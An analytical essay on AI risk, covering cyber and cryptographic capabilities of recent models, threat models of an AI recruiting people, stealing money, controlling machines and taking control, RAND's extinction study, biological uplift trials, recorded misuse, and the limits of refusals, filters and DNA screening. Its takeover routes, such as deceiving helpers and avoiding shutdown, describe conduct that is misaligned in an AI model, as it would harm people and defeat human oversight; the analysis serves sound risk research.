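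Whether Mythos Preview was a leap depends on the skill, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some commentators had found the two models equally good, partly because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the top score on the older tests.

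The evidence on discovering flaws is harder to interpret. By Epoch's count, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they spent more on looking. When the model examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch thinks that Mythos Preview may be as good at finding flaws as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Its main advantages are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which save both attackers and defenders a lot of time.

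Nobody has publicly established Senator Mark Warner's claim, made at a Senate hearing in June, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and an opinion article in Persuasion later stated that Rudd had "confirmed" it. An unnamed official told the Associated Press, for *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The safest reading is that Mythos quickly found flaws in highly secure systems, which is alarming in itself.

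Between January and mid-November 2026, organisations recorded more than 100,000 flaws, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that the French site Clubic published in November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied to 2025. However, the flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders can repair only the ones they know about.

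Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, so the damage depends on who finds a flaw first and how long the repair takes. Epoch expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", and that restricting them would deprive defenders of their use. If the experts are right, restricting one model gives only limited protection.

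### Breaking codes

Most hacking exploits a mistake in a particular program. Breaking encryption is more serious, because banks, governments and software makers worldwide rely on the same few mathematical problems being too hard to solve. In November 2026, AI started to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption.

Early that month, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption still used in some places. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack using a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

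"Quasi-polynomial" means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but far more slowly than exponentially. A typical exponential algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, and a typical quasi-polynomial one takes *n* to the power log₂ *n*. If *n* is 1,000, the first number has 302 digits and the second has 30. The second is vastly smaller, but it is still far too many steps to carry out. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Anthropic's attack.

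The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards. The group expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems. Someone would also have to build a suitable quantum computer before the attack could be used.

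Less is publicly known about a separate set of findings on weaknesses in cryptography now in use, which Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government. Officials urged organisations to switch to newer systems faster, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause such research.

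None of this amounts to a catastrophe, but it is the clearest case so far of thought alone, without a laboratory or factory, producing something that could be used as a weapon. A single discovery of this kind could affect every system that uses the same mathematics. Because an algorithm can be copied in seconds, it could spread widely during the years it takes to replace encryption across the world.

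### Persuasion, money and hired people

An AI with no body can still have people act for it. Amodei points out that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. The AI needs a way to communicate with people and something to offer them, such as an argument, a false identity or money. Through them, it can then carry out physical tasks and use their accounts and authority.

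How persuasive AI could become is disputed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that it will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They may be right about the average person, but an AI that can talk to millions of people would need to persuade only a few of them. If it approached ten million people and only one in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have a hundred helpers. But nearly ten million people would have refused, and any of them might report it, so the need for secrecy probably limits this route more than persuasive skill does. Secrecy matters less if the request looks harmless or the person asking already has authority.

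An AI could get the money to pay people by hacking. Epoch's review includes a test on 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview exploited every contract it was tested on. These contracts had known weaknesses, so the result does not show that the model could steal from any contract, but it does make it hard to dismiss the idea that an AI could steal enough to pay people.

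The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* suggests that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and "simply hire people to do any necessary tasks". This would be harder than "simply" implies, because banks freeze accounts, employees talk to each other, and some jobs require skills that few people have. Criminal organisations hire people despite these difficulties, but they rarely do it on a large scale for long without the police noticing.

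### Control of machines

A system that controls machines can cause physical harm without persuading anyone. It needs a machine capable of causing that harm and access to it, either granted by the owner or gained by breaking in. RAND, an American research organisation, warns in a report that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. It adds that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

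Factories, power stations and water systems already run on networked computers. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated industrial system called Cooling Tower. In the evaluation it published, the model failed because it got stuck on the ordinary office-type computers before it reached the industrial ones. Epoch notes that the Institute has since reported that the version released to Anthropic's partners succeeded completely in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model scored zero.

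Breaking a machine is easier than using it for a long project. An attacker who shuts down a power station needs control only briefly, but one who wants robots to build weapons needs them to keep working for months, with electricity, spare parts and repairs, and their owners can disconnect them during that time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. The participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan made in advance. All three would shorten the time an attacker had control.

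### "AI as Normal Technology"

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known general argument against the claim that intelligence leads to power. They argue that AI will change the world through the same slow process as electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies, and that people can control AI by familiar means.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates capability (what a system can do) from power (what it is in a position to do). Slides for a talk of the same name by Narayanan divide the spread of a technology into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try the products, and then everyone else changes how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, for example, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the work done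 in them. A more capable model speeds up the first stage and perhaps the second, but a hospital still has to decide whether to trust it with patients.

The strongest form of the argument is about control as well as delay. Nobody has to give an AI the authority to launch missiles or run a power grid just because it would be good at it. Organisations hand over dangerous tasks slowly, with checks, and keep the ability to take them back. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. The people in charge will also have AI tools. On this view, the chimpanzee comparison is wrong because a superintelligence would face a whole society with computers, laws, armies and other AI systems, rather than unaided human brains.

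This argument is persuasive about power that people grant, but much less so about power that a system, or the person using it, takes. An attack on encryption, for example, works against people who have never used AI. Slow adoption can even make matters worse, because an attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to repair its software. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that defenders got Mythos first and used it to find a great many software flaws. But whether defenders keep getting new models first depends on decisions by a few companies.

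In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, the blogger oliviahelens argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That is logically correct, but gradual effects would still give people time to react, and the optimistic argument mostly depends on that. She accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because an abnormal technology makes it especially important not to slow down the defence.

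Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Naam's figures show that a task in real company work has to be short before AI does it reliably, which is what one would expect if there is a big gap between models and useful products. The cryptographic discoveries are harder to reconcile with such a gap, because they went from a model's output to a matter of national security within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's mind over a single product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they were puzzled that people had moved towards their view merely because GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same standard, it would take a series of impressive hacking models, rather than one, to refute them.

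### RAND's extinction study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether these routes together could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. They counted only complete extinction, since a few thousand survivors might be able to rebuild the species.

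The RAND team examined three threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusions, which are more varied than the headline suggests.

| Threat | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even all 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves, and killing 99.99 per cent of people would leave 800,000 alive | Not shown to be a likely extinction risk, but not ruled out |
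| Geoengineering | Someone would have to make several hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases without being stopped | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would be instrumental |

In every case, the researchers thought, extinction would require someone or something to aim at it and to overcome major constraints. They listed four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
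- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping and into not noticing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The last is perhaps the hardest today, because data centres depend on power stations, chip factories and repairs, all of which need people. But Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

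The study is useful because it replaces a vague fear with a list of requirements that people can check. Its method has two weaknesses. First, the researchers considered only threats that people already understand, and a superintelligence might find others. The Existential Risk Observatory compares this to trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than oneself. This difficulty is unavoidable, but it also weakens confident predictions of doom, since "it would think of something" is not evidence. Second, the researchers mostly considered the threats one at a time, although their report says that a capable enough enemy might combine them. A combination would be more dangerous because the survivors of a pandemic, for example, would be much easier to kill.

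The hypothesis was also easier to defend than the headline suggests, because only a *conclusive* scenario could refute it. The researchers themselves said geoengineering could potentially falsify it.

### Causing a catastrophe and ruling afterwards

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that RAND used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's population of 9 million. An AI that took control in a similar way would then have unlimited time to do anything else, including cause human extinction.

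The example shows that a small number of deaths can be enough to break resistance, but it leaves out most of what made the surrender possible. German troops were already in the country, more bombers were ready, and the Dutch knew whom to surrender to and what would happen if they refused. Germany then needed soldiers, police and Dutch officials to run the occupation. If an AI killed 1,150 people without any of this, the most likely response to the atrocity would be a hunt for the computers it was running on.

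Causing a catastrophe takes much less power than ruling afterwards. Chin counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as catastrophic. Several million is less than a tenth of one per cent of humanity. An attacker could cause that much harm with one success in one area, and would not need to survive, hide or have anyone's cooperation afterwards. Ruling requires something closer to a decisive strategic advantage, because a ruler has to find and defeat resistance, keep supplies moving and go on being obeyed for years, against opponents who learn from each attempt.

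The evidence from hacking and cryptography mostly concerns the power to disrupt. It shows that AI can break systems people believed were secure, but gives little reason to think it could run a country. Amodei believes his country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", but he is describing millions of copies that outdo the best people at statecraft, research and military technology as well as hacking. A terrorist needs only a small part of that capability. A government that wants lasting power already has an army, a budget and officials who obey it, so AI has less to add. A misaligned system working alone has the hardest task, since it would have to acquire all three while people could still switch it off.

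In one respect, it would be easier for an AI to rule people than to wipe them out. RAND's extinction scenario requires an AI that can operate without human maintainers, whereas an AI that ruled could keep people working in the power stations and chip factories. Because it needed people, it might not kill them for a time, but it could still take control from them.

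## How individuals and small groups could use AI for mass destruction

A terrorist who wants only to destroy needs far less power than someone who wants to rule, yet attacks that kill thousands are very rare. The usual explanation is that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that this protection might not last. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need no large facilities or rare materials, and would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

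Amodei, who quotes Joy, adds that people able to cause mass destruction may be especially unlikely to want to. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious disease, and Amodei believes even they lacked the ability to. He fears that AI will give disturbed loners the abilities of a virologist without the years of training, which few of them would complete.

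### Motive and ability in numbers

Some invented numbers show how much the risk could grow if AI gave more people the skill to carry out mass killings. Suppose that over a decade, one person in a million will seriously want to kill as many people as possible. If 30,000 people have the skill to do it, the expected number with both motive and skill is 30,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.03. If AI gives that skill to 10 million people, the expected number is 10, although nobody has become more malicious. The chance that at least one such person exists is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number, so it rises from about 3 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent.

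Besides motive and skill, an attacker has to keep working for months, get hold of materials, and carry out the plan without making a fatal mistake or being arrested. The table adds probabilities for these stages, which are invented like the earlier ones. They are based on the assumption that experts do better at each stage, because they are used to long projects, have ordinary reasons to order materials, and notice their own mistakes.

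| Stage | Existing experts | People whom AI makes capable |
|---|---|---|
| Have the skill | 30,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Also have the motive (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.03 | 10 |
| Persist (80% of experts, 20% of others) | 0.024 | 2 |
| Obtain materials (50%, 25%) | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| Succeed (30%, 10%) | 0.0036 | 0.05 |

The second column has 333 times as many people with both motive and skill as the first, but only 14 times as many successful attacks. The second column still implies about a one-in-twenty chance of a mass-casualty attack within the decade. Most of the serious objections to the argument amount to the claim that one of the percentages in the lower rows is much smaller than people fear.

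Amodei thinks the best objection is that many violent people are disturbed and erratic, and may not have the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI to guide them. Disease may also appeal to them less than guns, because it could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit military-style fantasies. Amodei accepts all this but considers it "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and some terrorists are extremely patient. The hijackers of 11 September 2001, for example, put a great deal of time and effort into their attack.

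Averages can obscure this patient minority, so it is not very reassuring that the typical would-be mass murderer is disorganised. Suppose eight of the ten people in the second column give up at once, while the other two belong to a disciplined group. Each of these two has an 80 per cent chance of persisting, a 50 per cent chance of getting materials and the same 10 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is higher than before even though fewer people persist on average.

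AI could also change the lower rows of the table. Amodei compares its help to technical support that guides a customer through a complicated repair, except that it might last for weeks or months. AI would help existing experts too, though the table shows them as unchanged.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom considered the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far more through luck than through careful policy. If it does draw one, it will have no way to uninvent the technology.

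Bostrom's best-known illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Physicists could not be sure of this before they had done the research. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the energy of the atom at home with ordinary materials. Governments could have banned the materials and watched everyone who might have them, but a few people willing to destroy a city would have been enough to make cities uninhabitable.

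Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

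The remedies Bostrom discusses are unattractive. One is policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt, which might require constant surveillance of everyone. He recognises that this would give enormous power to whoever ran the surveillance. Another is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which is easier to accept but requires knowing in advance which are which.

"Easy nukes" is useful because it isolates the effect of ability. It leaves out the requirements in the lower rows of the table, since nobody in the story needs patience, scarce materials or much luck. No weapon that AI has so far helped anyone to make is like that. AI could still bring the world closer to this scenario by enabling a determined amateur to make a weapon that would otherwise take a team of specialists, and researchers have tried to measure how far it has done so.

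### Tests of knowledge and planning

Researchers measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than with other available help, such as a search engine. Most of this research concerns biology, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond its first victims.

Knowledge tests are the simplest evidence. According to Epoch AI, models mostly scored below human experts on public biology tests in early 2023, then rapidly approached perfect scores on most of them. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Companies can no longer point to low scores as a sign of safety. But a high score is weak evidence of danger, because answering a test question doesn't require making the answer work in practice.

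*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* comes closer to real use by testing novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

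In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could combine such knowledge into a plan, as part of its safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The average score was 25 per cent for the control group, 42 per cent for people with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 per cent for people with Opus 4. Anthropic reports the scores with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control group's score.

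These ratios compare marks, so a plan with 63 per cent is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work as one with 25 per cent. It may not work at all, since every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 5 times would mean significant additional risk and that one below 2.8 times would be acceptable. But with the control group at 25 per cent, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times, though Anthropic also had an alternative threshold that used raw uplift. The result for Opus 4 was below the acceptable limit, but close enough that the company released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

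Amodei later wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas. Scores for written plans can't establish such an increase. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) is more careful and calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It also reports that a similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI, which suggests that the models, at least, had improved since then.

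Many people expected the improvement to continue. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI executives said in June 2025 that they expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's high-risk level for biology because the models might help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. The same month, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that most safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. They described amateurs who had taught themselves dangerous technical work, and judged that three models from 2024 could already give accurate guidance through the steps of one demanding laboratory project. However, they assessed only what the models wrote, without having novices follow the guidance in a laboratory.

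### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, supplied much of the missing evidence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, working without teachers on five harmless tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

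Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so there was no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. People with AI also got further on average, with a larger share of them reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

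Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. But the planned comparison was also weak. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to complete the core sequence, and so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence that AI did not have a huge effect in 2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

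The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials, combine the tasks into one project or avoid the police. These advantages make the low completion rate more reassuring, but an attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks.

### Why the results disagree

The same generation of models beat virologists at answering questions but barely helped novices do laboratory work. Part of the reason is that experts write the test questions, and a question in precise technical language already contains much of what a novice doesn't know, including what to ask. Experts can also recognise a bad answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to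 request the right things.

Some knowledge is also easier to show than to write down. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although judging whether cells are healthy is partly a visual skill. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

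The time allowed probably explains some of the difference too. A novice who can't find an answer online within a few hours gets it wrong in a short test, but may find it a few days later in an eight-week trial with unlimited attempts, where AI's advantage is then speed. This fits the result for growing cells, though it doesn't explain why so few people in either group finished the harder tasks.

The role of tacit knowledge remains unclear. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without it. Hong and colleagues found that novices were much better than expected at growing cells, which supposedly depends on tacit skill, but much worse than expected at the other two core tasks. Brent and McKelvey may therefore be right that people exaggerate this barrier in some kinds of work, but Hong's trial gives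 little support to the idea that good written instructions are enough.

A researcher on the trial, writing for METR, says that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He warns that real attackers might learn to use AI better than paid volunteers, or have tools that others build on it. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. He suggests running a new trial about every six months.

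### Evaluations of newer models

The models in that trial are now well behind the best ones. In June 2026 Anthropic published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, which it offers to the public with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5. The evaluation distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophe. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5 can do this, so it acts as if the model can. It treats the later Claude Opus 5 the same way.

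At the higher level, a model could replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of this, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. In its main weapons trial, each of five three-person teams had a biologist, someone with operational experience and an expert user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Reviewers also complained that the model made designs too complicated, was too optimistic at first, and sometimes carried out a request after identifying flaws in it.

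The most worrying result came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

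That may be true, but six teams is a small sample. If the ranking had been random, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five, so specialists could still have an advantage that the exercise missed. Every team had AI, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a comparison with people who worked without it. Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory. Anthropic itself gives less weight to short exercises because AI usually does worse in real work than in well-defined tests.

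These studies suggest that the first row of the table is growing, but not nearly as fast as test scores imply. The best evidence on complete novices shows a small effect at most. The evidence on trained people is newer and more worrying, but it comes from small exercises on paper. If AI mainly helps people who are already fairly skilled, there are far fewer than ten million potential attackers, but each is more likely to succeed.

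### Recorded misuse

Companies that run AI models can also see some of what people do with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. States carried out some of them, including a Russian espionage campaign, but those below involved criminals or small groups.

| Who | What they did | What Claude added |
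|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Stole companies' data and demanded money | In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking login data from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| A cell in northern Yemen | Worked on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles | Wrote guidance software in place of human engineers; a test launch apparently failed |
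| Freelancers in Russia | Designed attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision | Wrote and tested the core software, some of which ran on real electronics |
| An app studio in China | Ran more than 20 dating apps with AI characters posing as people | Held conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

Earlier reports show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware written by AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation, and according to the 2026 report, criminals and lone individuals now work in much the same way. CyberScoop notes that Chinese undergraduates ran one of the newer operations, which produced tools for breaking into software.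 After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the ability to organise AI systems, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

This is good evidence that AI can replace skilled labour in crime. It is less informative about mass destruction, because far fewer people want to kill millions than want money. The weapons cases also differ from the story about the disturbed loner, because the Yemeni and Russian groups already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude for work that would otherwise have required programmers. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and had no comparison group, so its statements about how much AI added are informed judgements.

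The five biological cases fit the story even less well, because all involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, whose research could be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't allege that any of them intended harm. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on a dangerous virus, but used only Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. They suggest that skilled people with institutional support are already getting useful help from AI, but the public record contains no case of AI turning an amateur into a biological attacker.

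### Refusals and filters

Developers try to stop an attack before its later stages, first by training the model to refuse. Anthropic, for example, gives Claude an absolute rule against helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Such training stops careless or half-hearted people, but Amodei accepts that users can trick any model into breaking its rules. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite safeguards. Much of that information also has legitimate uses, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten people could get instructions for a weapon.

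A second safeguard is a filter, a separate AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It can work even when someone has fooled the main model. Anthropic believes its filters are why the researcher who sent thousands of messages used only its weakest models, which had less protection.

Filters are hard to get right because so few users are dangerous. Suppose 10 million people ask a model about biology, ten of them are planning an attack, and a filter catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will probably flag all ten attackers, along with about 100,000 innocent people. Real filters screen messages rather than people, but they have the same problem. When Fable 5 came out, its filters sent so many harmless biology questions to a weaker model that Anthropic had to change them. The change cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, according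 to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

A further problem with advanced research is that the same request can come from someone developing a medicine or a poison. In three of the five biological cases, the filters let most or all of the work through. They had been built to keep novices away from known weapons, and the scientists were doing a different kind of work. Anthropic concluded that it has to know who its users are, and now offers its strongest biological capabilities only to people it has vetted. Banning individual accounts has a limited effect. One group that Anthropic removed in May 2026 was back within days, and sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

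Amodei says that filters account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. He worries that companies will drop them to save money, since each company pays for its own filter while everybody shares the benefit. He therefore wants governments to require some protections, beginning with transparency rules.

### Stolen, copied and open models

Refusals and filters guard against misuse only while the developer controls the model. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can run it without filters. Further training can also remove its tendency to refuse. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A lone attacker would be very unlikely to steal them, but could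 benefit if the thief passed them on.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies have distilled Claude without permission since February 2026, and it counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers had little to do with those subjects, but it did not gain the original model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, but the safety concern is still reasonable.

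The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, so an attacker doesn't have to steal them. This lets researchers study the model and users keep their data private, but the developer can't watch for misuse, ban an attacker or add a better filter later. METR's proposal for a laboratory trial every six months relies on companies being able to tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem, which they can't do once people have downloaded the model.

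The table shows how much open-weight models can weaken a filter. If a filter stops 90 per cent of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded with AI, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 0.05 to 0.005. If a fifth of those attackers use an equally capable open-weight model instead, it falls only to 0.014, and even a perfect filter would lower it only to 0.01. Open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, but that helps only until an open model is capable enough to make an attack possible.

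### DNA-synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order screen each order by comparing it with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who is buying. Screening limits access to materials, so it works whichever AI model an attacker uses. If it halved an attacker's chance of getting materials, the 0.014 in the last example would fall to 0.007.

In practice, suppliers' screening of orders has large gaps. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled a test order containing genetic material from a deadly historical virus. When he wrote in January 2026, no US federal law required suppliers to screen orders, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. AI may also make screening less effective. In Anthropic's evaluation, Mythos 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method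 for 2 of 10 test organisms. Anthropic says the model does not do this reliably, and a design that passes one method may fail another.

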